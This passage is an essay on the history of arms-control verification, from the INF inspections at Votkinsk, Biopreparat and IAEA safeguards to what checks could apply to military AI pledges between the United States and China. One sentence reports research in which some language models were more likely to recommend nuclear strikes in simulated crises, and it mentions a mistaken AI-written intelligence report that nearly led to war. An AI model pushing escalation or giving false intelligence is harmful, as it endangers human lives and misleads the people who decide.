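In September 1987 Soviet officials let three members of Congress and their advisers walk around the unfinished radar station. The visitors thought it poorly suited to running a missile defence, and said that it did not yet violate the treaty because it was not operating. The visit reduced the fear that the radar was meant for missile defence, but did not settle whether it broke the treaty. Construction stopped the next month. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the station had been a clear violation, and the government dismantled it.

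According to later Russian accounts, a lawful site in the far north would have needed two stations, built at great expense on permafrost. The accusers had been right about the breach, though the most alarmed of them had been wrong about its purpose. The treaty limited location and direction, which a satellite can see, but its exception for space tracking made purpose relevant too, and the two governments argued about purpose for six years. The satellite evidence was much the same in 1989 as in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

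### Yellow rain

In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that communist forces had used poisons in South-East Asia. His department then accused the Soviet Union of supplying them in breach of the ban on biological and toxin weapons. Hmong refugees from Laos had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then fell sick and died. Some brought out leaves with yellow spots, and an American university laboratory reported finding mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, on a few samples.

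Other scientists found that the spots were full of pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand and stood under a shower of bee droppings. Defenders of the accusation replied that bee droppings could not explain the deaths. But American and British government laboratories tested dozens more samples without confirming the toxins, which also occur naturally. When an American team interviewed refugees again, it found that many of their stories were second-hand or had changed.

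United Nations investigators could not enter Laos and reached no firm conclusion. The US government never formally withdrew the charge, although most outside scientists came to favour the bee explanation. American suspicion of Moscow was reasonable, because the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme at the time, but the programme was not evidence that these spots came from a weapon. The Semipalatinsk dispute could end with an agreed measurement because both governments opened their test sites. In this case, nobody could control how a leaf had been collected or go back to the place and day of an alleged attack.

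### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. President Reagan signed the treaty while his administration was still accusing the Soviet Union over the bomb tests, the radar and the yellow rain. Distrust was part of the reason for demanding intrusive verification, and the two sides were still able to agree on it.

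The hardest problem in verifying the 1987 INF Treaty was that the Soviet Union could have hidden production of a banned missile, the SS-20, behind production of a permitted one, the SS-25. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had made the SS-20 and still made the longer-range SS-25, and the two had very similar first stages. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile and had an X-ray machine at the gate. Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the American Pershing II, which the treaty also banned.

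In March 1990, the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without an X-ray while the two sides were still arguing over the machine's operating rules. Because the inspectors lived at the gate, the United States knew at once and could demand a solution.

Inspectors at missile bases had to make sure that an SS-25 canister did not contain an SS-20. They measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall, which formed a different pattern for each missile because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this as its example of a check that gives inspectors the information they need with little disruption to the host. The check also avoided the spying problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister.

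INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had first flown the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. They said the tests together showed that Russia had a ground-launched missile with a banned range, but they published little of the underlying intelligence.

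Russia said that the 9M729 missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of its own violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers. The United States and its main allies stayed away, because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly. NATO governments had already backed the American finding, and the United States left the treaty that August. In 2025, six years after the treaty ended, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at their country, and that it had once flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the American accusation was correct.

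The Votkinsk inspectors might not have detected the 9M729 even if they had stayed, because they were monitoring a different factory for a different kind of missile. American intelligence did detect it, but this did not save the treaty because Russia denied the charge and nobody could make it comply.

### Adequate or effective?

In the 1970s American officials said a treaty needed "adequate" verification. Opponents of arms control thought the word excused cheating, and the Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead. But when Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the new term to the Senate in 1988, he asked only that verification detect militarily significant cheating in time. Carter's officials had defended "adequate" verification in similar terms. Secretary of State James Baker later added that a good system should detect patterns of small violations too.

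People who want a strict standard argue that even a small breach shows bad faith, and that excusing it invites a larger one. Nitze's standard assumes that no system catches everything, so demanding perfection would rule out every treaty. A single 160-kiloton test would have given the Soviet Union almost no military advantage, so under Nitze's standard it would hardly have mattered if the United States had missed it. Under the stricter standard, the test would have been a violation like any other.

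The Office of Technology Assessment compares deciding how much verification is enough to deciding how thin the ice on a river must be to deter two neighbours who have promised not to cross. How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on the consequences of being caught and the gain from cheating. Estimating the chance of detection is a technical task, but weighing the consequences and the gain takes judgement.

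The American standard for verification became stricter over time. In 1974 the government considered it adequate to estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests within a factor of two. By 1987 it wanted a factor of 1.3, which was the claimed accuracy of the cable method it was promoting. The change was larger than these figures suggest, because the original factor of two applied at a 90% confidence level and would have been about 2.5 at the 95% level that officials used later. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought the government had chosen the standard to suit its preferred equipment. It also calculated that seismic stations could reach the same 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated, without foreign staff at every large test.

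According to Daley's summary, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence sets a plausible range of risk, and political actors decide how much of that risk to tolerate. Some also use real uncertainty as a tactic. For example, a state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which may make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that an evader could do this easily, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

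The Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big enough to muffle an explosion above ten kilotons. Experts' estimates of the smallest test that could be reliably detected ranged from one to ten kilotons. They disagreed partly about seismology, but also about what the Soviet Union would accept and what risks it would take.

Gallagher's thesis explains the changing yield standard and the haggling of 1963 well, but evidence still made a difference. The calibration at Semipalatinsk removed the accusers' best argument, and the satellite pictures of Krasnoyarsk left Moscow defending a story it later gave up. Evidence had the most effect when the two sides had agreed in advance on what a measurement would mean.

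Nitze's standard does not fit pledges about AI well. A state that builds missiles in secret needs many of them to gain an advantage, so its rival has time to notice. But if a government promises that a human will approve every major attack, one breach may start a war, and detecting it a week later would be too late to respond.

### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers the most optimistic reading of this history. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and agreements restricting tests. He found that the strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failure and that these systems caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, although some weaker predecessors had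 missed serious violations. Successful cheating would not appear in this record, however, and the case of Russia's 9M729 missile counts as a success by this measure even though the INF Treaty collapsed.

Baker applies the lesson to the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms built into the chips would monitor the training. He compares each likely objection with one that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but he roughly estimates that the costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear energy plants. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, so he recommends starting with a limited scheme that states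 can extend when they want to.

These comparisons hold only if somebody first develops chip checks that are secure, affordable and able to protect secrets. Baker also thought that states would accept less expense and disruption for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, while dangerous AI systems have no comparable signal.

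His case is strongest for rules about training. One of his examples would require developers to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an agreed test. Like the 150-kiloton limit, that rule has a number and a way of measuring it, while a promise that an officer will really consider a target before approving it has neither. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, while researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

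*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a study by Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, gives a bleaker picture. It sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight: compliance checks by an independent body, self-reporting, consultation between the parties only, or none. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

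The count came from a two-day research event and gives a minor regional accord the same weight as a superpower treaty, so it is better evidence of how often states accept inspection than of how well inspection works. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, but the INF Treaty supports only the point about vulnerability. They also say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries feared undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it, which fits Votkinsk better. They fear that military AI agreements will resemble the biological weapons ban, which has signatures and voluntary reports but no inspectors. They propose that willing states write rules without waiting for the great powers, as 111 countries did for cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that agreement, and their use of military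 AI worries other governments most.

Joint experiments may be the part of the nuclear record that is easiest to apply to AI. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, many of which governments later wrote into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. In an exercise for the Shenzhen pledge, officers might study some proposed targets carefully and approve others without reading them, while foreign inspectors tried to tell the two apart using the records the host was willing to share. If the inspectors did no better than chance, both governments would know that those records could not verify the pledge.

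## Can inspectors confirm that a civilian programme has no military side?

The inspectors at Votkinsk knew what a banned missile looked like. Confirming that a civilian programme has no military side is harder, because the laboratories and factories are legal and inspectors must rule out that anyone there also works for the army. American and British teams tried this at Soviet biological laboratories in the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does it for nuclear energy in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. India, which has nuclear weapons, agreed in 2006 to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones.

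### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. A year later the Communist Party's Central Committee created Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian products and also developed weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996), it had 18 research institutes, five factories and 25,000 employees, about 1,000 of them scientists. Leitenberg found no figure for the share who worked on weapons.

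Biopreparat officially belonged to a civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industry. But its first head was a general, its 150 managers were officers on loan from the Defence Ministry, and its customer was a directorate of that ministry. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), it actually reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff.

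Much of the civilian work was genuine, which made the cover convincing. Some enterprises, including two in Vilnius, apparently had no part in the weapons programme. Others kept mothballed equipment in idle workshops, ready to produce set quantities of particular agents when ordered. A peacetime visitor to one of these would have seen a chemical plant with some unused workshops.

Few Soviet officials knew about this. As late as 1992, the Foreign Ministry claimed to know nothing about Biopreparat's operations. If that is true, some diplomats may have believed what they said when they told other governments that the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty.

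Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the military had told the politicians to sign the treaty because, without international controls, nobody would know. Many Soviet officers also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was turning the laboratories over to cancer research. The Soviet health minister visited them in August 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. In compulsory briefings, the KGB later told Biopreparat's scientists that the American weapons programme was continuing. The American pledge was sincere, but a tour of partly converted laboratories could not prove that to people who expected deception.

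### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, an army microbiology site in the city, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, two doctors who had handled the outbreak presented the meat explanation in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Some of the American scientists present, including Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

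Meselson and several colleagues were able to work in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and bereaved families, and a government list of the dead compiled for compensation payments. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) presents data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

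They were then able to map where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these locations, 60 were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The first people fell ill two days later. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip on that Monday but not again before the first illnesses, and seldom during the rest of the month.

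Tainted meat would not make people sick along a line that matched the wind direction on one day. Meselson and colleagues concluded that people had inhaled spores that escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, and estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

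None of the evidence on the map came from inside the compound, so a state that refuses inspection may still be unable to hide an accident. But the study did not establish what the army had been doing with anthrax. Officers at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, and vaccine research could also lead to a small release of spores. The study also came 13 years after the accident and was possible only because the government that had hidden the records had collapsed. And because Compound 19 belonged to the army, the study provided no evidence about Biopreparat.

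### What the visitors saw

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. (CISSM (2013), from a University of Maryland research centre, gives the month as October, and Zilinskas gives March.) He described a network of nominally civilian laboratories that Western intelligence had only partly identified. American analysts had listed nine suspected biological weapons sites, and the count soon rose to 16 and then 20. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a later, broader count of five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

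President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that there was a programme but agreed to let American and British experts visit. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in all the visits, recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that long negotiations over the terms gave the Soviet side time to clean the sites and prepare cover stories.

The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, the hosts closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that chambers for testing explosive dispersal were for agriculture and that specialised milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors thought they were being lied to, but they couldn't examine documents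 and had to argue over taking samples.

In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted "a lag in implementing" the treaty, and in April he issued a decree banning further violations. Under a joint statement that September, American and British teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia, in practice after giving 24 hours' notice. For military sites, the statement only set up working groups to discuss access. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the visits under discussion would include samples, recordings and talks with staff.

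In 1993 and 1994 the teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. At the new sites they found large production halls in hardened buildings, space for weapons-filling lines, and containment equipment far beyond what the current work required. Because they could make only four visits, they had to argue about which buildings each visit covered. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site.

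Russia demanded return visits, including two to sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty.

The last visits took place in early 1994. More talks followed, but the process ended in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered. The American and British teams had never entered a Russian military biological site. Kelly says their visits confirmed the intelligence about past violations but produced no "smoking gun", since every site they saw could also have served peaceful purposes. According to Zilinskas, Russian officials have since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and now describe the old programme as purely defensive.

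Testimony from people who had worked at Biopreparat exposed it. Pasechnik could tell the inspectors what a room had been used for, which made a story about grinding salt hard to believe. Alibekov, who had escorted the inspectors on the Soviet side before he defected, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived them. Another defector reported that secret work had continued in parts of the sites that the inspectors never saw.

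Defectors can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, whom intelligence officers code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. His story was false, but the United States used it to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Pasechnik's account deserved more trust because inspectors could compare it with what they found at the sites he named, although their visits were too weak to uncover the programme on their own.

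### Weighing uranium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that the visitors to Obolensk lacked. A country can't build a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium, and both can be measured. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the books much as an auditor would. For each site and period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

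$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had removed anything, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider the plutonium figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

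Detection also has to happen before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It allows three months for the same material in spent fuel, because the country would first have to extract it, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors can account for the material in a reactor well because they can count fuel rods and seal containers. This is harder at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure its annual balance to within 1% of that amount. The error is then 70 kilograms, nearly nine times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, so the theft of 8 kilograms could go unnoticed in the annual accounts. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals, and draw up balances more often.

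Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, evaded nuclear material accounting by running a large secret enrichment programme with uranium it had never declared. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactor fuel in other buildings. In November 1990 all of that fuel was still there. The inspectors visited only agreed points at declared facilities, so the records they checked were correct but incomplete.

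After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to turn the declared fuel into one bomb, and it might have removed the fuel between inspections. The Gulf War stopped the work. In 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and with a defector's help they found the enrichment equipment. At one site they filmed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

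The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared places, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular one. In 1997 its members therefore approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries may sign. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. The host may use managed access to protect secrets. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force.

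Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium. In 2003 Iran kept them out of Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for several months while it renovated the rooms. The cloths still picked up traces of enriched uranium that Iran couldn't remove, whereas the hosts at Obolensk had disguised a laboratory's use by cleaning it and inventing a story.

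Inspectors still had to learn where to look. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002 and that the IAEA confirmed the violations afterwards. The agency can't punish anyone itself, but it reports to its board, which may refer a case to the Security Council.

For a country with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities that year. It calls this the *broader conclusion* and has reached it for about 70 countries in recent years. For countries without an Additional Protocol, its conclusion covers only the material they declared.

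The IAEA's broader conclusion is a judgement that inspectors looked widely and found no sign of diverted or undeclared nuclear material. It doesn't prove that there is none, and the IAEA has to renew it every year. It also leaves out much of what people mean by a military programme, including what a government intends to do later and weapons work that can be done without uranium, such as designing a warhead on a computer or testing its conventional explosives.

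### A chemical inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has a stronger rule on paper. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site, declared or not, and the accused member has no right to refuse. Wasil and colleagues put the notice period at 12 hours. However, the host can take up to four and a half days after the inspectors arrive to let them in, and can then use managed access to limit what they see.

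In the treaty's first 25 years no member requested one, although the United States repeatedly accused others of violations. Requesting an inspection carries several risks for the accuser. The inspectors may find nothing, which helps the accused. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know to direct inspectors to the right building. The accused may also respond with a challenge of its own, much as Russia responded to the visits at Biopreparat by asking to visit Pfizer. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but because no one has used it, there is no record of how well it works in practice.

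Routine checks under the same treaty have had mixed results. After Syria joined in 2013, international teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again, so either the declaration had been incomplete or the government had made more. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors visited sites his government had never declared.

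Dando and Whitby (2025), two specialists at the University of Bradford, think the biological weapons treaty will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. Inspectors would often have to distinguish defensive work from offensive work. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects in 2001. They included a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and a mock germ factory. The United States said the work was defensive and legal, but had not listed it in its annual declarations.

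### India draws a line

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it developed nuclear energy and nuclear weapons together. Canada supplied CIRUS, one of India's first reactors, for peaceful purposes only. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, in 1974, and called the explosion peaceful. Most countries then stopped selling India nuclear fuel and equipment.

In 2005 the United States offered to reopen this trade if India separated its civilian and military facilities. Under the plan India published in 2006, 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building would be under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Foreign suppliers already required safeguards on six of these, so the plan added eight. The eight reactors left outside safeguards were two near Madras, four at Kaiga and two at Tarapur. India also kept out its fast breeder reactors, its main military reactor (Dhruva)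 and its uranium enrichment plant. It agreed to shut the CIRUS reactor in 2010.

India decided for itself which of its nuclear facilities were civilian. It classed a facility as military if safeguards there would harm national security, or if the facility stood inside a larger military complex, even if its own work was civilian. India's separation plan also labelled several research institutes and heavy-water plants civilian without offering them for safeguards, so outsiders had only India's statement to rely on.

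The arrangement is easy to check at the listed reactors. Inspectors count the fuel, and imported uranium can't leave the safeguarded system without appearing in the accounts. But inspectors have no general right to look for undeclared work elsewhere in India, because the Additional Protocol that India later accepted mainly covers reports about exports. The same government department runs the civilian and military sides, and nothing in the plan stops an engineer from moving between them.

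The main dispute was about uranium that inspectors would not see. India mined around 300 tonnes a year, less than its reactors needed. Four physicists from India and Pakistan, Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana, argued in 2006 that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free Indian uranium for weapons. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had publicly recommended doing this. Natural uranium used only briefly in a reactor yields a little under a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium per tonne, so a hundred tonnes could yield about 90 kilograms, or 11 significant quantities, but only if India had enough reactor and processing capacity.

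Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who supported the deal, replied that India already had enough uranium in the ground for all the weapons it was likely to want. He thought the arsenal was small because the government chose to keep it small. He saw the fuel shortage as a temporary result of too little mining.

Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from about 50 warheads in 2006 to about 180 in 2025, but this doesn't show who was right. India might have built as many without imports, and the estimates rest on assumptions about how much plutonium it makes. Both sides could also accept that India had kept its pledge, because it had promised to keep imported uranium out of its weapons, while the physicists were worried about what it would do with its own uranium.

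### What could cross the line

| | Biopreparat | Nuclear safeguards | India's separation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did outsiders count? | Suspected sites, largely from defectors' accounts | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Material at the listed facilities |
| Who could enter? | American and British teams, at a few civilian sites | IAEA inspectors, at declared sites and, with a protocol, some others | IAEA inspectors, at the listed facilities |
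| Could material cross unseen? | Yes | Declared material with difficulty, undeclared material more easily | Imported uranium with difficulty, domestic uranium freely |
| Could people cross unseen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody has found a good way to stop people from taking knowledge from civilian programmes to military ones. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate this because an engineer who knows how to build a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. The need for material gives biological inspectors less protection, since a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one.

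AI is closer to biology in this regard, and in one respect harder to verify. Taking plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so the same equation would give zero. An engineer could also help the army while employed in a civilian job, and swabbing a computer would not reveal what it had been used for. China's policy of military–civil fusion openly encourages the kind of exchange between civilian firms and the army that Biopreparat had to hide.

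Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which are scarce, and inspectors can count the chips in a large cluster. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose two checks that resemble nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of chips are true and that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. They limit the proposal to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested.

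Such accounts could make it hard to hide the training of a leading model, but they would be much less useful for checking how an army uses a finished one. Even if inspectors could account for the work of a 10,000-chip cluster to within 1%, they could miss the work of 100 chips. That is far too little to train a leading model, but it could be enough to run an existing one for a military headquarters.

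India's uranium dispute could also recur with chips. Suppose a country promises to use imported chips only for civilian work, and inspectors confirm that all of them are used that way. The country could then move the chips it makes at home from its universities to its army without breaking the promise.

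## What have governments pledged about military AI, and what checks came with it?

Governments' pledges about military AI don't identify any sites to inspect or any inspectors, whereas India's nuclear separation plan listed the reactors that inspectors could enter. One of the AI pledges is known mainly from a television interview.

| Pledge | Commitment | Form | Parties | Provision for checking |
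|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching summaries of a meeting | United States, China | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Separate summaries by each government | United States, China | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Spoken, with no agreed text | United States, China | None |
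| Political Declaration, 2023 | Lawful use, senior oversight, testing and a way to switch systems off | Non-binding declaration | Almost 60 states, without China or Russia | Each army audits itself |
| REAIM summit, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing | Non-binding declaration | 35 states, without the United States or China | States share information if security allows |
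| UN talks, November 2026 | To develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 | Mandate for further talks | The 128 parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Undecided |

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese accounts match most closely on the oldest of the two governments' three agreements. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, but that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

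The Lima wording covers only the final decision. An AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles, or give a president options that leaned towards escalation, and the president would still make the decision. War on the Rocks (2026), an American journal of military affairs, cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear strikes in simulated crises. It also describes a near miss in the spring of 2026, when a mistaken AI-written intelligence report almost brought the two countries to war. The word "maintain" also implies that humans already had control, so neither government had to change anything.

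In May 2026 the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold formal talks on AI with the United States. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. The two rivals can share that concern without discussing their own militaries' AI.

Trump and Xi announced more at the White House that September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an American fact sheet promised a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese summary, as War on the Rocks quotes it, was more general. It stated that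 the two countries "can continue their dialogue" and that AI must stay under human control.

They also differed over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" two months later.

Before the September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Bessent still expected the dialogue to produce something practical. He said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

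The pledge on military decisions came nine days later, in Shenzhen. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration on nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). All three governments published it in nearly the same words. None of its four points concerned AI, and the US broadcaster VOA did not find the pledge on military decisions in any written statement from the talks.

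Putting the pledge in writing would have made it harder to dispute, but not binding. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But anyone can quote the declaration back to the three governments, whereas a Chinese official could dispute Bessent's account by saying that Xi had agreed to something else.

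### "Involved" and "under control"

Bessent said humans should be "involved" in military decisions, while Xinhua wrote that AI should remain "under human control". The two phrases permit different things. Suppose a commander launches fifty armed drones with orders to attack any tank inside a marked area, and keeps a button that recalls them. The drones are under human control in a fairly ordinary sense, but no human is involved in choosing individual tanks. Now suppose software proposes the tanks one at a time and a tired officer accepts every proposal within seconds. The officer is involved in each strike but controls very little.

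Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking the agreement while sincerely believing that it had kept the agreement as it understood it. Xi's phrase also may not be mainly about weapons, because the party has domestic reasons to want AI under control. War on the Rocks notes that the Chinese leadership sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security.

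"Major" causes a similar problem, because an action can be major in its size or in its consequences. Using a single drone to sink a coastguard vessel near Taiwan would be a tiny operation, but it could start a war. Using an automatic defence system to shoot down two hundred incoming missiles would be a large operation, but few governments would want an officer to approve each shot. A government accused of a breach could choose whichever meaning cleared it.

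China and the United States had already used one phrase to mean different things that year. After the Beijing summit in May, both spoke of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the White House presented a package of practical deals, while the Chinese government presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. She calls the ambiguity "mutually useful", which is fair for a slogan, but ambiguity is much less useful in a rule that one side may later accuse the other of breaking.

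### Declarations that anyone may join

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will use military AI lawfully, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, train the people who use the systems, test the systems, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The revision dropped a passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

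Under the declaration, endorsing states should build their systems with methods and records that their own defence personnel can audit. This is a sensible way for an army to check that its weapons work, but it gives outsiders no assurance, because the auditors and the people they audit answer to the same minister.

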